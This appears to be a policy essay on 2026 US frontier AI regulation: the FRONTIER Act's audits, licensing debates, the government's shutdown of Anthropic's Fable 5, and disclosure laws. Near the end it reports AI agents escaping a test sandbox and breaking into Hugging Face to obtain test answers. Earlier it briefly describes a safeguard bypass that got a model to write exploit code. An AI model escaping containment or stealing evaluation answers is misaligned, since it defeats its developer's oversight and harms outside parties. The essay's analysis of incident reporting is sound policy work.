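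Neel Guha and colleagues at Stanford had raised similar doubts in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), an essay on whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing could work in practice. They asked who in government would enforce such rules, how legislators would keep their scope from growing, and which measurements anyone could use when experts had no technical consensus. The essay predates the first state frontier AI law and the bills now before Congress, but its questions are still useful for assessing those bills.

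### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It covered jobs, research and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. Seven weeks later they introduced the much shorter FRONTIER Act, which kept the frontier rules but changed most of them. The table compares the June draft with the text of the FRONTIER Act dated 22 July.

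| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Publish model reports and report incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $50 million in revenue the year before | All developers of models above 10²⁶ operations |
| Publish and follow a framework | Those with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
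| Compliance audit | Twice a year, by a licensed verifier | Once a year, by any competent and independent auditor |
| Adequacy audit | Twice a year, for the same companies | At least every six months, by a licensed verifier, only for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Yearly statement and fee |
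| Commerce Department | CAISI licenses verifiers, with $100 million a year authorised | A new under secretary licenses verifiers and sets minimum requirements for frameworks |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

The new thresholds loosen the rules for some companies and tighten them for others. A developer that earned $600 million last year but spent $400 million on AI over three years would have faced two full audits a year under the June draft and would face none under the July text. A start-up that earned $20 million a year and spent $1.2 billion on AI over the same three years would have had no duties under the June draft. Under the July text, it would have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit.

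King found a gap in the bill's thresholds. The adequacy audit applies only to companies with both high revenue and high spending, so a research company could spend well over $10 billion, sell nothing and avoid it. The company would also avoid the framework and compliance audit requirements, which depend on revenue too. King would apply the duties to any company with either high revenue or high spending.

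Under both versions, the verifier judges whether a company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined by comparing a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risks. This cost-benefit test sets no fixed level of safety. Suppose a model brings $5 billion a year in benefits and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the verifier estimates the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion a year and the model passes. At 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree by that much, so one could pass a model that the other would fail. A very useful model could also pass with risks that would make a less useful one fail.

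An applicant for a verifier's licence would have to submit its methods in advance, and the under secretary could approve the application only after finding those methods adequate. This would give the government some influence over how verifiers make the estimate, but would leave Guha's question about measurements mostly to the verifiers and the officials who license them.

The bill does more to protect auditors' independence. In a compliance audit, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It loses its licence if the models it assessed turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The June draft lacked this exception, so a verifier could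 have lost its licence because a developer ignored its recommendation.

However, the bill leaves out Ball's main safeguard against lenient verifiers. It gives developers no safe harbour, so they have no legal protection to lose when their verifier is disgraced. It also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless victims can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few verifiers could pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and perhaps nobody would take the job without some protection. But the immunity makes the threat of losing their licence the main deterrent to leniency, and that threat depends on a capable office in the Commerce Department.

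The July text contains little detail about that office. It creates the under secretary in a single definition and authorises no budget, apart from registration fees that cover the cost of registration. A LessWrong post titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this criticism. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the requirements for frameworks and the licensing rules for verifiers. The first adequacy audits would not have to begin until a year after the first suitable verifier got its licence.

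The requirements for frameworks could make the bill stricter than it looks. The July text lets officials set minimum requirements but doesn't specify what kind. The under secretary could require each company to state the level of risk at which it would stop a release, leaving the company to choose that level, or could set the level for all companies, which would put a performance standard in the bill. An analyst therefore can't finish ranking the bill until the rules exist.

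The bill's limits on expanding its scope are more reassuring to free-market analysts. The under secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would exempt smaller companies, but may not lower them. King criticises this because a future developer might build a dangerous model with less computing power. He would let officials move the computing threshold in either direction, or add a test of what a model can do. Either change would make the law better at identifying dangerous models, but would give officials discretion that free-market analysts usually want to limit.

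### Support and opposition

King calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far for governing the risks of frontier AI. He likes that it keeps technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date, and that verifiers would compete on quality, speed and price. King works at the think tank where Ball was a senior fellow, so their endorsements of private verifiers are not entirely independent. Ball had called the June draft imperfect but "a giant leap" from where Congress had been earlier in the year.

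*Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the centre-right American Action Forum, was more cautious. It described the June draft as a middle way between heavy and light regulation, in which companies must show that they have identified and managed risks but may build their systems as they like. It questioned whether audits and transparency would be enough when the risks are hard to anticipate. It also doubted that developing a model, which the draft reserved for federal law, could be clearly separated from deploying one, which the draft left to the states.

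That division drew much of the early opposition. The law firm briefing *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026) noted that the draft's three-year limit on state laws could cover the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. It also noted that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the provision. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

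The July text narrowed preemption to new state duties on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. This won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the June draft "net-negative as written", but described the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". OpenAI has also endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's support is weak evidence that the bill is mild, because a large developer may be able to afford audits more easily than its rivals.

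Free-market opponents of compulsory certification object to its cost. In April, the Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, opposed a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would direct the Energy Department to develop certification procedures and licensing requirements. It argued that established developers might cope with such a system while start-ups fell behind. The objection is weaker against the adequacy audits in the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill, because a company that has spent $10 billion on AI is not a start-up in any ordinary sense. It applies better to the act's compliance audits, which could reach a young company with modest revenue and large investors.

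Preemption may matter more to free-market support. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute wanted a federal law mainly to displace state laws. By early December Trahan had a revised FRONTIER Act, and Hashim and colleagues wrote that neither it nor the two rival bills would preempt stronger state laws. A developer could then face both federal and state audits. Analysts who accepted the July text to get a single national rule would have lost most of what they wanted from it.

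### If the auditor needs a licence, does the developer have one?

If government licenses auditors and bars companies from operating without an audit, a sceptic could say that it is indirectly licensing the companies, because officials control who may do the audits. Whether that is right depends on what a company needs from the auditor.

A rule that only requires a company to hire an auditor is not a licence in the usual sense, because the company can release a model before the audit takes place. But if the company needs a favourable opinion before release, the auditor has the same power as a licensing official. Using a private auditor makes little difference to a company that can't get approval, although it may be able to try another firm.

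The July text of the FRONTIER Act mostly falls on the milder side. A very large developer must keep a licensed verifier, open its records and answer each report within 14 days by describing what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill does not expressly require a favourable opinion, and the developer may release new models between reports. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly said the June draft was not a regime of "pre-market review or licensing". The July bill added a separate power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model in an emergency, but the burden is on the government to act.

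The registration clause closely resembles registration as Milton Friedman defined it, in which the clerk can't turn anyone away, though on paper it looks more like a licence. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current statement on file. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the under secretary no express power to reject a complete one. The penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day, a very small sum for a large developer.

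The harder case is a company that no verifier will take. The duty to hire one starts only after the under secretary has licensed a verifier with room for a client, so the government can't put companies in breach simply by licensing nobody. But if the only available verifier later closed, or refused a particular company, that company would be breaking the law even though no official had turned it down. It could be fined up to $1 million a day. A company just above the $5 billion threshold earns about $4.6 million a day on average, so it could survive the fine for a while. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, even though the company would have no way to comply.

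Congress could fix this with a clause that suspends the audit duty when no licensed verifier is available. With that clause, the FRONTIER Act's audits would clearly be less restrictive than licensing. Without it, they would still be less restrictive for any company that can find a verifier, and the number of verifiers would matter as much as the wording of the bill. The July text at least requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on the number of verifiers and whether they can meet demand.

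Ball's compulsory option is a form of licensing. He suggested that government could require the largest developers to hold certificates "in order to participate in the AI field". A developer without one would have to stop, even if it had broken no other rule and harmed nobody. Developers would need prior approval from a private body, though they could choose among several. This may be better than licensing by a single agency, but analysts who oppose licensing because they think companies should not need permission have the same reason to oppose Ball's option.

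## Licensing and other powers to block a release

Unlike the other instruments, licensing blocks a release when officials do nothing. If a developer tells a government office that a new model is ready and never hears back, it can still release the model under a disclosure law or an ordinary audit rule, but a licensing rule requires it to wait for approval.

Only a ban is more restrictive than licensing. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet department to control the technology and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Thierer and a colleague attacked it in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They noted that Sanders also wanted to fund public programmes from AI companies' returns, which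 a pause would shrink.

### The free-market case against licensing

Free-market analysts argue that a licence keeps newcomers out, and most of their evidence is about occupational licensing. Ross cites an estimate that American licensing laws eliminate 2.85 million jobs and add $203 billion a year to what consumers pay. The figures come from work by Morris Kleiner and other economists, published in 2011 and 2015. Ross also reports that one worker in four needed a licence by 2017, up from one in 20 in the 1950s. A newspaper column, the R Street Institute's *Licensing the future* (2026), puts the share at about 22%. It adds that licensed workers are 24% less likely than unlicensed ones to change occupation, and that people with state-specific licences move between states 36% less often.

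These numbers are weak evidence about frontier AI. They cover millions of people in hundreds of trades, while a frontier licence would affect perhaps a dozen companies, and the cost of training a model already keeps almost everyone else out. Some of the 24% gap may also have nothing to do with licensing, since people who spend years training for a job, as accountants do, have good reason to stay in it. Economists can compare states that license a trade with states that don't, but they have no set of similar places with different rules for frontier models.

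The way licences come about may apply to AI better than the numbers do. Twenty-nine states and the District of Columbia license auctioneers, and on average they require 94 days of education or experience, an exam and $278 in fees. According to Ross, legislatures typically imposed these rules in the 1970s and 1980s because auctioneers' associations asked for them. Free-market analysts call this capture, meaning that people already in a business shape the rules to keep out competitors. According to a Reason column on AI regulation, Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018 that large companies have this kind of advantage, saying that Facebook had the resources to follow new rules while a smaller company just getting started might struggle.

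Licensing also requires officials to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and they may not know enough to do so. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball wrote in June 2026 that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had any experience of frontier AI. The administration had hired someone who did to run CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, but senior officials fired him within days. Ball had worked in the administration and was well placed to know, although he was about to join a company that the officials would be judging. His complaint is about the government's current staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards of frontier models before release, which suggests that a state can acquire the skill if it pays for it.

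An official who can refuse a licence can do so as punishment. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes this argument from the political left. Its hypothetical examples are a president who holds back one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which his family has invested, and a president who gives one party early access to a model before an election. The think tank offers no evidence that either has happened. Friedman illustrated the same worry with the Texas pharmacists' oath.

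Officials who can block a release have a reason to delay it even when delay does more harm than good. Ball points out that developers earn back much of the cost of a model in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). If an official took an extra week to review a model, a company of that size could lose up to $900 million, though the actual loss would be much smaller because its older models would go on selling. The official would lose none of that money, but would be blamed for approving a model that criminals then used to shut down a hospital.

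Safety advocates can reply that companies have the opposite bias. A developer that releases a model too early keeps the revenue, while other people bear most of the harm from a catastrophe if the developer can't pay the damages. If other people bear the harm from mistakes by both officials and companies, the officials' bias isn't enough to show that companies should make the decision.

### June and July 2026

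Officials had talked about licensing since the spring. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). In May, President Trump withdrew an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's time to review a model from 90 days to 30 and added a clause disclaiming any licensing requirement. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, pushed for the clause. David Sacks secured the shorter review period and a voluntary scheme, when others wanted a compulsory one.

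The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and people usually refer to it as Executive Order 14409. It works like this:

1. The National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests, how good a model must be at cyberattacks to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies.
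3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the wait before a public release can be longer than 30 days, because the public normally gets a model after the partners do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to join, and that a government that collects sensitive details about the most powerful models becomes a target for hackers.

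The disclaimer means only that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence. The order doesn't forbid agencies to use their existing powers, which a later section expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few organisations for defensive work. On Friday 12 June the US government sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality,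 so it switched both models off for everyone.

The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic describes its response in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It gave the same exploit task to other models, and all of them succeeded, including some much weaker ones already on sale. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also leads to more refusals of harmless requests from programmers. The company also promised government evaluators earlier access to its models and safeguards, and computing power for their tests.

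The department dropped its licence requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable came back the next day after nearly three weeks offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

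OpenAI had meanwhile planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model to only about 20 companies. The government had approved each company, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI was less specific in its announcement, saying that it was limiting the preview at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that everyone would get the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

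On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and said that companies alone decide when to release their models.

### Why Ball and the Center for American Progress called it licensing

When Trump signed the order, Ball predicted that it would work as an involuntary licence, and by late June he thought events had proved him right. His main reason was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. Without a standard, officials had no basis for approving a release, so Ball expected them to refuse every request. The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 was shorter than that expectation implied.

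The Center for American Progress argued that OpenAI could not refuse the government's request to limit a release without risking having its own models forced off the market. The government had done that to a competitor's best models two weeks before OpenAI's preview. The think tank still thinks another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos, and it wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

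The evidence on who has to act first is more mixed. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June without asking anyone, but from 12 June it needed permission. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the department most likely relied on a 2018 export law, which lets it tell a company privately that certain exports need a licence. Officials had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. With GPT-5.6, no known legal order stopped OpenAI from launching on 26 June, so the White House official was probably right about the law, but Ball and the Center for American Progress were right that a prudent company wouldn't have tested it.

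An ordinary licensing statute would have been gentler in some ways, because such statutes usually give applicants published criteria, and often a deadline and a right of appeal. Anthropic had none of these in June. Analysts who rank licensing as the most restrictive option normally compare it with having no federal rule, but the absence of a statute didn't protect Anthropic. Ball draws a parallel with the cryptocurrency industry, where he says even most hardcore libertarians came to prefer clear regulation after the Biden administration used raw state power against it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 27 June reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the administration to write down a process for reviewing models. These two companies are the best able to comply with such a process, so start-ups may not share their preference.

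### Since August

An official said in early August that the administration had finished the voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but the administration didn't publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. On 9 September, Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that only the big companies had read the rules and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from left and right wanted the text released. This selective preview is the best evidence in the episode for the free-market fear of regulatory capture, because a newcomer can't prepare for a review whose rules only its competitors have read.

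Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). He listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who may see the framework and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

By then the White House had a second body at work, the "Super Intelligence Force" (SI Force), which Trump had announced on 4 October under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, and was also meant to prevent overregulation (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). Twelve days after the announcement, it told developers to report incidents and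 warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The SI Force later set the 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors.

Neither demand is a licence, because a company can release a model while it is still looking for an auditor. Congress also hasn't passed a law requiring frontier developers to meet either demand, so whether they comply depends partly on whether they remember what happened to Fable.

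### Four powers that are hard to classify

Several existing and proposed powers can stop a release without being licences in the ordinary sense. They differ mainly in whether the release can go ahead if officials do not respond.

| Power | If officials do nothing | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | The model stays unreleased | An official |
| Compulsory testing with a government veto | The company can probably release the model after the test | An official, using the tester's findings |
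| Court order | The company can release the model | A judge |
| Waiting period | The wait ends by itself | Nobody, once the time is up |
| Export controls by letter | Before the letter, the company can release the model; afterwards, the ban continues | The Commerce Department |

In June 2026 Amodei, who no longer thought disclosure was enough, proposed compulsory tests for models above a computing threshold. A qualified outside body would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in any of these areas. Amodei also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

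The proposal is a licence if the company must wait for officials to approve its model after the test, but only a blocking power if it may release the model unless they object. Amodei's essay doesn't make clear which he means. He models the scheme on the Federal Aviation Administration, which suggests a licence, because a manufacturer can't put a new airliner into service until the agency has certified it. But he also writes of a release being "blocked or reversed", and officials can reverse a release only if the model is already out.

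**A court order.** By October Anthropic had moved towards having courts decide whether to block a model, as in its request to Governor Newsom for court-ordered blocks. On 16 October Politico published a federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under that bill too, the government would have to go to court, and could block a model only by showing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one before Congress.

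If a judge had reviewed the Fable case, officials would have had to produce the Amazon report and explain why it justified withdrawing a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic would have answered that much weaker models could write the same exploit. On those facts, the government would probably have lost under a test of imminent catastrophe. That should reassure free-market analysts, but safety advocates have reason to worry about cases in which the danger is real and officials can't yet prove it. Courts would also need to act quickly, especially on models that anyone can download, because an order issued a week after release can't retrieve the copies.

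Amodei's November outline would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. No official has to approve anything, so nobody can use the rule to reward a friend or punish a critic. It gives officials as little discretion as a disclosure law with a fixed list, but it is slower and more costly for developers because it delays every company it covers, including those whose models are harmless.

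How much a 90-day wait would slow a developer depends on what its staff can do in the meantime. If a company produces a new generation of models every 180 days, stopping all work on the next generation during the wait would lengthen each cycle to 270 days and reduce its output from about two generations a year to 1.35. The actual effect would be smaller, since researchers could continue working with the older model. The wait improves safety only if someone uses the time to examine the new model and has the power to act on what they find. The outline would provide both, with evaluators to examine the model and a power to block its release.

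**Export controls.** Formally, these restrict who may receive a product, not whether a company may sell it at home. In June they blocked Fable entirely because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. A developer that checked every user's passport could have kept it running for Americans, but with some loss of privacy. Export controls give officials the most freedom of the four powers, because officials can use them without a new law, a published order or an independent test. A free-market analyst should like this power less than any other in the group, including an ordinary licence. It is also the only one the federal government has used against a frontier model.

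### Planes, drugs and the "DMV for AI"

Amodei compares frontier AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. The argument is that air travel still thrives even though officials can block an unsafe airliner.

Amodei's three examples don't all support the same kind of regulation. Airliners and new drugs need approval in advance, but American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and the government can order a recall if the cars don't meet them. That arrangement combines a standard with a power to reverse a release, so it is well below licensing on the free-market scale. Amodei also offers no evidence on how much certification contributes to the safety of flying. Lawsuits, crash investigations and the airlines' fear of losing passengers must also contribute.

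The comparison with drugs is also awkward for Amodei because he criticizes drug regulation in the same essay. He complains that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that most drugs won't work, and he fears that they will hold up cures that AI helps to discover. Free-market analysts have said much the same about drug approval for decades, and they can fairly ask why an AI regulator wouldn't develop the same habits. Amodei answers that AI itself is more dangerous than the products it helps to invent.

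A Just Security article argues that AI models are harder to test than drugs. A drug is a single compound with a known formula, while a model can behave differently depending on how someone has modified it, what users type and which other systems it can reach. The article still supports compulsory review for cyberattack risks, which are easier to test because a tester can check whether a software flaw exists and whether the model exploits it. It argues that a voluntary scheme can't bind reckless developers, who matter most.

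Fable is a hard case for that argument. Nobody disputed that the model had exploited a real flaw, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether this was dangerous when other models could do it too. A test can show what a model does, but someone still has to decide what level of danger is unacceptable. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale to help with that decision. It would score a method of evading safeguards on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it requires and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion.

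Sacks objected in August that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap against China, which wouldn't adopt the same constraints. Kahn reports that Amodei had already answered the charge that he wanted to shut out competitors. Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often through exemptions.

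Kahn replied that plenty of regulated industries do well. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and most people are glad that the state tests drivers. These examples answer the claim that regulation kills competition, but they give weaker support for licensing in particular. Ross uses restaurants as an example of inspection, a milder tool than licensing, because many cities inspect kitchens but don't license cooks. Driving tests are part of a licensing system, but they apply to people who use cars, so the AI equivalent would be a licence for users, which Amodei hasn't proposed.

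Kahn is less convincing on China. He notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, but labelling takes a developer very little time, and Sacks was worried about months of waiting.

The prediction about queues depends on staffing. Suppose one government team takes 30 days to test a model and tests one at a time, so it finishes about 12 a year. If developers submit 24, a dozen will still be waiting at the end of the year, and the next company to apply will wait another year. A second team would remove the queue. Congress could also protect developers from a shortage of testers by treating a model as approved if officials haven't answered within 30 days. The rule would then no longer be a licence in the sense that free-market analysts fear most, but it would also let a dangerous model through whenever the testers fell behind.

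## Why safety advocates say disclosure is not enough

A safety advocate can agree that licensing is slow and invites favouritism, and still think that disclosure is too weak. The usual complaint, that transparency alone won't keep people safe, combines four claims:

- A disclosure law sets no minimum level of safety.
- Nobody has to check what a company publishes.
- The company may not know about a danger, or may not have to report it.
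- A company that finds its model dangerous, and says so, can release it anyway.

Legislators could greatly narrow the gaps in reporting with a better disclosure law, but the other complaints require a different kind of rule.

### An argument from 2023

Before any state had a frontier AI law, safety researchers were already arguing that disclosure was not enough. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons why the most capable models are hard to regulate. A model can have dangerous abilities that nobody expected or noticed, its developer can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and the abilities can spread quickly to other people.

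"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", a 2023 paper, concludes that government needs safety standards, visibility into what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. It treats disclosure as one source of visibility, along with monitoring and whistleblower protection, meant to show regulators what to regulate. For enforcement, it suggests an authority that could punish violations, or licences for releasing and perhaps developing a model. It also warns about overregulation. The contributors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim.

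SB 53 provides much of the visibility and some enforcement, since large developers must follow their own safety frameworks. Its only standards are the ones each company writes for itself.

### No minimum level of safety

In November 2025, two months after Newsom signed SB 53, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published the memo *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. ARI considered the law a good first step but pointed out that a large developer could comply by writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they matter. A developer that had promised more could drop the promise by publishing a new policy.

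The nearest real example is Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk often says that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors.

ARI wanted federal agencies to have the power to turn the industry's best practices into binding minimum standards. It also cited the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed, which would have required developers to adopt reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A month after ARI cited the bill, Hochul signed a version that resembles SB 53.

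John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute gives the main free-market answer in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. If officials set a minimum standard today, it might require the wrong precautions, and companies might do no more than meet it. Anyone can also now read xAI's framework, compare it with Anthropic's and switch providers.

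The point about speed is strong, but the point about customers is much weaker, because most of the people who would die in an AI-assisted pandemic are not xAI's customers. They are in the same position as the neighbours of Breyer's steel mill.

ARI argued that a weak federal law might stay weak, because Congress can take years to change a law even when most members agree on the change. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct SB 53. Free-market analysts can reply that a bad federal safety standard would last just as long. ARI proposed letting an agency adjust which models and incidents the law covers, but this would give officials the discretion those analysts want to limit.

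### Nobody has to check

SB 53 forbids misleading statements, but ARI objected that the state has no systematic way to find them and that the attorney general would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* similarly argues that the law has companies disclose what they intend to do, when safety depends on what they can demonstrate.

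The best-known example is the tobacco industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned and SB 53 was meant to implement, says that transparency alone is insufficient, because tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. ARI quotes this passage from the report, which also calls for independent bodies to verify what AI companies say.

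*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, gives a more favourable account of the law. It describes an approach in which companies design their own precautions and government bodies verify their claims. This describes the law's aim better than its text, which, as the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) points out, does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or even a follow-up report.

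California has since passed two laws on auditing, neither of which requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Under SB 813, the government approves auditors, and a company that hires one can cite the audit in its defence if sued. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029.

Free-market analysts can answer that whistleblowers and fines already discourage lying, and that a poor compulsory check may do harm. Even Bullock, who supports audits, expects Illinois's auditors to go easy on the developers who pay them. A lenient auditor's approval could reassure people more than a document known to be the company's own account. That risk is a good reason to design audits carefully, but relying on whistleblowers and fines leaves no way to catch a company that lies well and has loyal staff.

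### What the company doesn't know or needn't report

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the service that fetched software for them, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

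OpenAI may have had no duty to tell any American state. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is identical in California, New York and Illinois. It has four categories, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The remaining one covers a model's behaviour only if all of these conditions hold:

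1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It does so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
3. The incident demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide it, so it is uncertain whether they were deceptive. The test was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled setting, not an attack on a real company, so the second condition is arguably met. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

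KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, since the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself. The duty also applies only to models above the law's computing threshold, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the unreleased model qualifies.

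OpenAI did report the breach to European regulators. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", meaning those that lead to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for AI products with a specific purpose, before they added rules for general models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a literal reading would exclude data theft. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches". The duty to report also depends on whether the company has put a model on the EU market. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July,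 when the incident was already under way. OpenAI might have had no duty to report if the unreleased model had been the only one to escape.

Other incidents involving OpenAI's systems in 2026 turned on the same European definition.

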